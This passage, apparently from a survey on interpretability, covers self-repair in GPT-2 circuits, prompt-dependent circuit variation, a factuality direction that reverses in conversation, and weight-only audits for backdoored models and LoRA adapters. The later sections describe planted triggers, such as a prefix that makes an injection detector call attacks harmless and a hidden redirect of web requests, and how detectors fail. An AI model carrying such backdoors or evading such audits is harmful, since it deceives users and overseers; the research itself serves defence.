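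Interaction is rare in some of the toy models that researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. A tool called Tracr compiles each model's weights from a short program, so the model's mechanism is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In a trained model, features share dimensions, so a method that ranks components correctly in compiled models may do worse.

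### Self-repair

The recipient circuit also has heads that become important mainly after others are removed, an effect called self-repair. GPT-2 Small has three primary name movers and eight documented backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured how far the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell from its value of 2.57 in the intact model.

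| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the separate effects add up fairly well, but there is a large interaction between the groups. Removing only the primary heads causes a loss of 0.28, removing only the backups causes a loss of 0.30, and removing both causes a loss of 1.30, so 0.72 of the joint loss appears only when both groups are missing. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The pattern resembles a trait that needs at least one of two genes, and is a milder version of what happened with the pair of rows in DNABERT-2.

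Gong and colleagues traced how the model recovers. In the intact model, the primary heads directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference and the backups contribute 0.57. When the primary heads are removed, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68. To check that this rise matters, they removed the primary heads while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

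The backups account for only part of the recovery. The other 133 heads had a combined direct contribution of −0.77 in the intact model, which rose to +0.39 after the primary heads were removed, a change about as large as the backups'. Some of these heads normally push towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them pushes towards the correct name instead once the name movers are ablated.

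A perfectly dormant backup would look the same as an irrelevant head in any test that examines one head at a time in the intact model. Trying every combination of heads is impractical. Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' alternative, requires a known set of primary heads S. For every other head u, it calculates

score(u) = size of u's effect after removing S − size of u's effect in the intact model

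The size of an effect is the change in the model's whole output distribution. The score includes interactions of every order between u and the heads in S, so they don't need to be calculated separately. Each candidate needs only two more runs over the prompts.

With the three primary heads as S, conditional co-ablation scored a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, though only four of the eight documented backups were among its top eight heads. The strongest standard attribution method applied to the intact model reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the primary heads, also in the intact model, reached 93%, but removing the heads it chose reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation. When the researchers replaced S with other sets of three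 heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure for conditional co-ablation fell to about 40%, so its scores depend on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more chosen by their score. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing the next ten strongest induction heads in only five. They also compared the scores with direct measurements of repair for four kinds of head in GPT-2 Small, and the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

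The label "backup" also covers heads that behave differently. Four of the eight resemble the primary name movers most closely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were working, so they do not really act as backups. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the primary heads were ablated. These figures come from patching in activations from a contrast prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, so the sizes of the interactions in the two studies are not directly comparable.

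Removing more of a model can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 26 heads of the recipient circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name when it is not. Their effect in the intact model therefore does not predict even the direction of their effect in the damaged one.

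### Interactions between distant layers

The interacting name movers are all in the last three layers of a small model. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for interaction between parts further apart in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. For five pairs of prompts about who gave something to whom, Khemais searched for a circuit of up to six heads and MLP layers. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each of these, Khemais set the first head and the first MLP layer that the search had found to zero, separately and together, and calculated

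|joint effect − sum of separate effects| / sum of the sizes of the separate effects

The results were 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327. The parts in each pair were two or three layers apart, so they interacted across layers. Three pairs from one task in one model cannot show how common this is.

A second experiment suggests that an additive prediction can be accurate even when the parts don't work independently. Khemais used five four-layer transformers trained on a synthetic task and edited the weights of parts in two or more layers. The prediction subtracted what each part had contributed on the intact run and assumed that nothing else changed. Its error splits exactly into an error for each layer edited alone and an interaction between layers. Across 1,440 measurements, the median size of the combined single-layer errors was 0.31 logits and that of the interaction was 0.59, but the median total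 error was only 0.30 because the two often had opposite signs and partly cancelled. With one pair of heads, the median single-layer error was 3.85 and the median total error was 0.11.

Ideally, an auditor could calculate from the weights how large such interactions could be. Khemais derived part of what this calculation needs, an upper limit on how much an attention head can respond to a small change at one earlier token. In 12 tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the response never exceeded the limit. The limit was 12 to 111 times larger than the observed response when calculated with the activations from the actual prompt, and typically about 170,000 times larger when properties of the weights replaced most of those activations. Combining such limits across several layers would multiply the excess, so they are not yet a practical way to rule out interactions without running the model.

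### When the answer is entirely an interaction

Researchers can also keep the model intact and divide up the variation between prompts. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the start and end dates of a conference, such as January 13 and March 13, followed by a new start date, such as May 13. The model had to supply the month in which an equally long period would end, which here is July. They used every combination of the three months A, B and C, and split the activation at the last token into

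φ(A, B, C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

This is an analysis of variance (ANOVA), the technique that grew out of Fisher's partition. The first term is the average over all prompts. Each single-month term is the average for that month minus the overall average. Each pair term is the average for that pair minus the overall average and the pair's two single-month terms. The last term is whatever remains.

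The answer is C + B − A, counted around a cycle of 12 months. Knowing only one or two of the three months leaves all 12 answers equally likely, so no sum of single-month and pair terms can represent the answer. It must therefore be in the last term, which depends on all three months. The task is a 12-month version of the "exactly one present" rule at p = 0.5.

The decomposition does not show which terms the model uses, so Arora and colleagues removed them one at a time. In layers 15 to 17, removing the term for A and B, which represents the interval between the first two months, sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, removing the three-way term had this effect instead. Removing the other two pair terms made little difference, although they had a similarly regular structure. When the researchers changed the interval in the A and B term, the model's answer moved towards the month that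 fitted the new interval.

Arora and colleagues then discarded everything in the activation except the overall average and the three-way term. When they did this in the later layers, the model had the right month among its top three choices more often than the intact model, which did so 85% of the time. They suggest that the discarded terms may interfere with the answer in the last few layers. They found a similar progression from pair terms to three-way terms in other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

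These are interactions between words in the prompt, so they do not contradict the low residuals that Ma and colleagues found when removing features. By layer 18, the model has combined the three months into a representation of the answer, and later layers may only need to read it. Removing features at that point could have nearly additive effects, because earlier layers have already computed the interaction.

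### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose a researcher treats the primary name movers and their backups as two parts and removes each on half of all runs. Using Gong and colleagues' figures, an additive formula would explain 87% of the variance in the logit difference, which is an SAR₁ of 13%. But when both groups are missing, the interaction makes up 55% of the damage. The formula still explains most of the variance because only a quarter of the runs lack both groups, and because it can account for some of the extra damage by giving each group a larger average effect. An additive formula can therefore leave only a few per cent of the variance unexplained even when particular combinations of parts interact strongly.

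How additive the effects are also depends on the size of the change. If the curvature of the later computation is roughly constant, halving every removed contribution halves the separate effects and quarters each pairwise interaction. Variance depends on the squares of these effects, so the additive variance falls to a quarter and the interaction variance to a sixteenth. A small residual should then fall to about a quarter of its original size. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, as expected. Removing a whole head or MLP layer is usually a much larger change than removing one feature at one position, so it can produce larger interactions.

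The choice of parts to remove also determines whether redundancy can appear. Ma and colleagues' 16 features are all in the same activation vector, so removing one doesn't change the contributions of the others, although later layers can still compensate. The researchers also choose the features that are most active on the prompt, which tends to exclude backup features. By contrast, an attention head in a later layer can become more active to replace an earlier one, because it calculates its output from whatever the earlier heads have left in the residual stream.

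Random sets of heads avoid the bias towards active parts, but they are unlikely to include both a mechanism and its replacement. This is probably why Gong and colleagues found almost no interaction within a random set of heads, although the 11 name movers in the same model interacted strongly. An auditor who removes suspicious parts one at a time faces the same difficulty. If a hidden behaviour has a backup, it may survive every removal, so each part may appear not to matter.

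## Do the same internal parts do the same job across prompts?

A part's effect can change with the prompt, much as a gene's can change with the environment. If an auditor wants to give each part of a model a single label, the role found on one set of prompts must hold on others, including prompts nobody has tried.

### Circuits change with the wording

Automated methods usually find a circuit by scoring the connections between a model's components on a set of prompts and keeping the ones that matter most. Researchers then compare two circuits by their overlap:

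overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts followed various templates, only some of which put a relative clause between subject and verb. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap between groups. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

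In one example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit from one prompt favoured the wrong verb form on another. The prompts began "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", and their circuits had an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the intact model favoured the expected verb form by 12 percentage points and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 7, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the other form by 22. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, preserving 26 of 35 points. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

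They also tested the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, to see whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. They compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss. For closing quotation marks, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one. For choosing between "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03, so the templates share structure in both models, but no more in the sparse one. Making the models sparser did increase the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between different tasks.

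On the recipient task from the previous section, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped the circuits for individual prompts by similarity. The circuits in GPT-2 Small split mainly by the order in which the two names appear, while those in a Gemma model depended more on finer details of the prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the same work also found that a name mover head can carry quite different internal signals under different templates while still copying the name.

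Larger parts look more stable across prompts than smaller ones. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts that mattered most, which formed that example's circuit. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of the parts in each circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The figure was 3.9% when the parts were single neurons.

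But the heads and layers that recurred were mostly not specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under a second. A whole MLP layer can appear in every circuit because every task needs it, so we can infer little from its recurrence about what it does in any of them. The same caution applies to *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which rephrased rating instructions for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The overlap in components stayed above 45% in every comparison, even where the connections between them changed.

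### A new sample can matter more than a new wording

Some of this variation appears even when the wording stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. At that ratio, the average effect accounts for 80% of the connection's mean squared effect, and variation between prompts accounts for the other 20%. Exact patching is too slow for most uses, and a common gradient-based approximation often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

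Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from random resamples of the same prompts had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases, but they show that a difference between two circuits needn't come from the wording. Wu and colleagues' templates also differ in grammatical structure, which is a larger change than a paraphrase.

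Better scoring removes some of the instability. Wu and colleagues' method tracks how each activation changes as the input shifts from one prompt to its contrast. The circuits it found were at least as consistent across samples as those from the standard method, and often more so. This test kept templates separate, so the improvement doesn't account for the differences between them.

### Different circuits, same computation

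Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. The rule stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

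In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. It does not by itself show that models process rare and common words differently, because the connections found in only one band were almost as useful on the other conditions. When the researchers added these connections to those shared by all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the original band and 73.3 points on the other conditions. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

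A second test swapped activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

To check that their test could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start signalled whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP layers did the reverse. This time the same procedure found a clear difference, with an overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

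The bands did differ in some ways. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits from rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The models' predictions also settled in later layers when the words were rare. Changing how common the words are is a mild intervention, so the result doesn't establish that one mechanism handles Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates.

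### Telling three explanations apart

When two sets of prompts yield different circuits, the model may be computing differently, the discovery method may be noisy, or several circuits may do the job equally well. The explanations predict different results in three experiments:

| Explanation | More data or better scoring | Using the circuit on the other prompts | Removing its distinctive parts from the full model |
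|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes differently | Circuits still differ | Accuracy falls | Harms one set of prompts and spares the other |
| The discovery method is noisy | Circuits become more alike | Accuracy holds | Does little harm |
| Several circuits are equivalent | Circuits may still differ | Accuracy holds | Does little harm until the alternatives go too |

A failed transfer isn't conclusive, because a circuit may be too small for harder prompts. Removing parts from the full model is a more direct test, and Makou and colleagues used it to establish that their two-rule models had two mechanisms. In the copying task, removing any one circuit left at most one correct answer in 225, so the 75 circuits can't be independent backups for one another. They seem to share an essential core, while the connections around it can vary.

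An analyst's choices can produce very different circuits for the same model and task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small and the recipient task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a standard statement of which layers matter most and how widely the computation is spread. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

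Holding one choice fixed at a time shows where the disagreement comes from:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of statements that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Method of removing connections | 70.1% |
| Measure of circuit quality | 59.4% |

Circuit size matters a great deal here and the prompts hardly at all, although Mahale tried only two prompt variants. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and over a quarter had 10,000, and the overlap between circuits of those two sizes can't exceed 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still conflicted on the layers.

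Mahale argues that these circuits are not versions of one mechanism, because they succeed on different examples. Their agreement, after correcting for what their accuracy would produce by chance, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low score is limited evidence, because the smallest circuits were right only about half the time and their successes may be largely luck. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and their few errors could come from the way the method disables everything outside the circuit. Transfer and removal tests would be more informative than comparing errors.

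Noise of this kind can't easily explain Wu and colleagues' result, because they used one method throughout and the circuits still grouped by template. The model may use different computations for different templates, or the method may consistently pick one of several equivalent circuits for each template. The reversed verb prediction supports the first explanation, but it comes from a single pair, and a circuit found on one prompt may lack parts needed for another.

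### Certifying a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackle sensitivity to the sample directly. They delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, run the discovery method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part stays in the circuit if it is selected in more than a fraction τ of runs, and the method rules it out if it is absent in more than τ. It drops the undecided parts. Every firm decision then has a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, of staying the same after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

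r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The paper's usual settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1, which is a guarantee against one change. At the same τ, a guarantee against 59 changes requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which works only with a large dataset.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, they reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the standard method. On a harder version with shifted prompts, they were about the same size as the standard circuits but more accurate, at 91% compared with 85%. Dropping unstable parts therefore seems to remove some that mattered only for a particular sample.

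The guarantee covers one discovery method and small changes to one dataset, so it doesn't extend to other methods or entirely new templates. The certified circuit may also be one of several that would work. This stability can hide a backdoor from an auditor. If a part responds only to the backdoor's trigger and the method has firmly ruled that part out, it is guaranteed to stay out of the circuit even if the auditor adds up to r triggered prompts to the dataset.

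### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Directions in a model's activations can also change meaning, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on circuit discovery. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with either answer filled in, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate factual answers from false ones. The meaning of the classifier's direction reversed after a short conversation in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model replied accordingly. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data, to find a direction that tracked facts even when the model was supposed to give wrong answers.

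They then replayed longer conversations, including one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model makes mystical claims about chakras. On general questions the new direction still separated factual answers from false ones. On questions about the topic of the conversation it reversed, so that false answers looked factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
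|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The general questions served as a control, showing that the classifier still worked in long contexts. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories presented as science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its underlying knowledge. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the subtler questions too poorly for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations.

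The direction may represent something like "what the current speaker would affirm" rather than factuality. In most conversations, the two coincide. Its role would then be stable, and only the label "factuality" would be wrong. The study isn't enough to tell, because it covers few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the change.

A mistaken label has practical consequences. In a separate experiment, the researchers pushed activations along a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. An intervention tested in one long context may therefore behave differently in another.

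### What a fixed label can cover

The weights don't change between prompts, so an auditor can record once which directions a matrix reads and writes. Whether a label such as "detects false statements" or "makes the verb agree" is correct also depends on what the rest of the model puts into the directions the matrix reads and what later layers do with its output.

Such a label is a prediction that the part will do the same job on other prompts. The prediction held for Makou and colleagues' copying circuits across word frequencies, but failed for the factuality direction across conversations. Neither result was apparent from the weights.

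## How well do audits that never run the model find hidden behaviour?

Backdoors are a hard test for audits that never run the model, because the hidden behaviour is designed to appear only in certain contexts. They are also a fair test, because the researchers who planted the backdoor know what an auditor should find. Results depend heavily on what the auditor has besides the suspect model. Some methods require a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models, others require the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and a few need only the suspect's weights.

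Most studies report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A method with a high AUROC can flag backdoored models, but it may not reveal what the trigger is or what the model does when the trigger appears.

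### Learning from labelled models

In 2019 the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare weight analysis with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the auditor had reference models for comparison. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

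Reese and colleagues also report that methods developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing. Some models had also learned exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A model can therefore have a trigger that nobody planted, so correctly detecting one does not prove that someone attacked the model.

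Several recent detectors examine LoRA adapters, which people share online for others to add to a public model. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds

ΔW = BA

where B and A are thin matrices. The auditor therefore receives the weight change directly and doesn't have to subtract the original model to find it.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a simple rule, such as "output HACKED after the token cf", should concentrate the change in a few directions. The strengths of these directions are the singular values of ΔW, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down. Two of their statistics are

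concentration = σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ

entropy = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

The other three statistics are ΔW's largest singular value, its overall size, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are unusually large. A simple classifier was trained on all five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, 20 numbers in total.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no mistakes, but a perfect result on 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, the test adapters used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the training adapters. The most informative statistic also differed between the base models (concentration in Qwen, entropy in Gemma and kurtosis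 in Llama), which is a reason to doubt that all backdoors leave the same signature.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested this approach on attacks absent from the training set. They compared three detectors on Llama-2-7B adapters from a public library. These included PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw weight changes, and Z-PEFT, their own classifier, which calculates spectral statistics separately for every attention head. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that were trained on three kinds of attack and tested on a fourth.

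| Trigger absent from training | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Rare words | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Sentence structure | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Writing style | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The detector that had been perfect on its own benchmark averaged 0.47 on this different collection of adapters, about the same as guessing. Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of this. In a separate test, the detector scored 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks even when it had trained on adapters with the same attack. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version that calculates five numbers instead of 20, and their library includes only two of the four attention matrices. Each of these differences may have lowered the score, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

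Z-PEFT did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.94, so detectors of this kind don't all fail on new attacks. But its AUROC fell to 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack, and to 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant absent from its training data. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. An auditor can't know in advance whether the detector will fail like this on an unfamiliar adapter.

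The size of the model also affects how well these audits work. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognise attempts to hijack a language model through its prompt, and backdoored some of them to label such an attempt harmless if it began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, a measure of how much the size of the weight change varied across an adapter's matrices separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the measure's AUROC was 0.65, and the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

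Even within the smaller model, the right threshold depended on the adapter's rank, which is the maximum number of independent directions in ΔW. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but needs suitable clean adapters to recalibrate the threshold.

Lelle also ran the adapters on prompts with various prefixes. The thresholds for this test worked on the larger model without adjustment. On the original cohort, the test caught 83–87% of backdoored adapters with no false positives, even when none of the prefixes resembled the trigger. But when the trigger was a sentence of ordinary English words, one of the test's two statistics failed completely.

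### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and study what fine-tuning changed. This method doesn't require examples of backdoored models, and it has produced the most specific findings so far.

Khilar's method, which returned "ledger" for the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, measures how strongly the weight change acts on every token in the vocabulary. For token k at one place in the network, the score is

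σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW xₖ‖

where xₖ is the token's typical representation at that layer in the trusted original model. On its own this score is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to change the same directions in a given base model whatever the task. Khilar therefore converts it to

z(k) = (σ(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

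and takes each token's highest value over several early layers. In three backdoored models tested both ways, the raw score never identified the trigger and the standardised one always did. The clean models don't have to come from the same task as the suspect, and six of them are enough.

Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 Medium, the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so detecting that some prefix was special would not have been enough. The conditions were still favourable because the trigger appeared in one training example in eight, the task was synthetic, and both models have fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar never ran the fixed procedure on a model with more than 0.5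 billion parameters.

An auditor can use a recovered token without understanding the backdoor. In six other backdoored models, deleting the token from prompts reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. But the auditor can't tell from the token what the model does after the trigger, or whether the backdoor still works. The method still ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model whose backdoor had stopped working.

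The same scores can flag a model without identifying a trigger, but differences in training can cause false alarms. In one test, the original version flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoored model. Backdoor designers can still evade a detector if they know how it works.

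Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for a backdoor's effect. The models examined were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a 270-million-parameter model, that write code for web requests. When the prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", a backdoored version changed the request's destination, for instance from billing.northwind.test to billing.northwind.invalid.

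A script turned the weight differences between each suspect model and the original into one page of text, without running any text through either model. For half of the page, it passed the embedding of each of 115 tokens from sample answers through the last MLP layer of both models. For each token, it listed the five vocabulary tokens whose scores the fine-tuning had raised most. In one backdoored model, the list for "test" included several forms of "invalid", which happened in none of 22 clean models. The other half of the page listed tokens aligned with the largest changes in every layer.

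GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged a model if it rated an unauthorised, security-relevant change as more likely than not.

| What GPT-6 Astra reviewed | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 40 of 47 |
| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored models, with the revealing rows removed | 0 of 47 |
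| Backdoored models, with as many other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, with a brief that allows the redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Models with a harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 flagged backdoored models. A correct description is more useful than a suspicious score because the auditor can compare it with what the supplier promised. The two tests that removed rows show that the verdict came from the evidence about the redirect, not something else on the page.

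### Can a reader tell a backdoor from a harmless rule?

A narrow hidden rule that applies only after a certain phrase can be harmless, so Bulut trained some models to follow rules of this kind, and 16 learned them reliably. In 13 of these, the phrase made the model rename a variable and write out a command-line option in full. In the other three, it made the model add a standard header to the request. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 16.

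This was partly because GPT-6 Astra recognised the changes as harmless. The page showed a token from the rule in 12 of the 16 cases. In four reviews the first finding concerned the harmless rule, though one of them got the details wrong, and the model gave all four a security risk of 10% or less. With only 16 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The instructions also made the distinction fairly easy by classing changes in where requests go as security-relevant and changes of naming and formatting as not.

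The different briefs are a harder test because the change to the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each backdoored model under a brief that allowed no redirect, one that allowed the redirect in that model, and one that allowed a different redirect. It gave the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the 47 models, so its judgement depended on whether the change was authorised.

But the page can't show when the change happens. A model that always redirected requests could produce much the same page as one that did so only after a secret phrase. GPT-6 Astra was therefore identifying unauthorised changes, but couldn't tell which were backdoors in the strict sense. For many audits that is enough, since an unrequested redirect is a problem either way. The distinction would matter if the supplier had permission to redirect some requests and the model redirected requests in the wrong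 circumstances.

As another control, Bulut trained clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, to check whether the word alone would cause a false alarm. Only two of the 736 resulting pages contained any form of the word, so the control provided little evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra would make that mistake.

Most of the difficult part of the audit seems to be done before GPT-6 Astra, the language model acting as auditor, reads anything. A simple script that looked for new words at positions belonging to web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the main tests, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant.

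Bulut had designed the page with this redirect in mind, and the page worked less well for other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a new kind of destination, six of 15 backdoors that sent an additional request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It also flagged two of the 16 models that had learned harmful rules proposed by another language model. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page about the last MLP layer was empty. The effects of attention weights also depend on the prompt, which makes them harder to summarise as a list of tokens.

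Running the models on a few prompts revealed more backdoors. Bulut ran the original and the suspect on the six example tasks, which did not contain the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect gave a much higher probability than the original did. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The backdoor had slightly changed the model's predictions even on ordinary prompts, where it still behaved correctly. The gain for the adapters was very large, but the gain for the fully fine-tuned models, from 40 to 46, could be chance (p = 0.07).

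Bulut also describes an earlier pilot in which a language model could analyse the weights with code it wrote itself. Given a clean and a backdoored version of the same model, it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models. It had often found the changed output, but tended not to call it a backdoor without finding a trigger.

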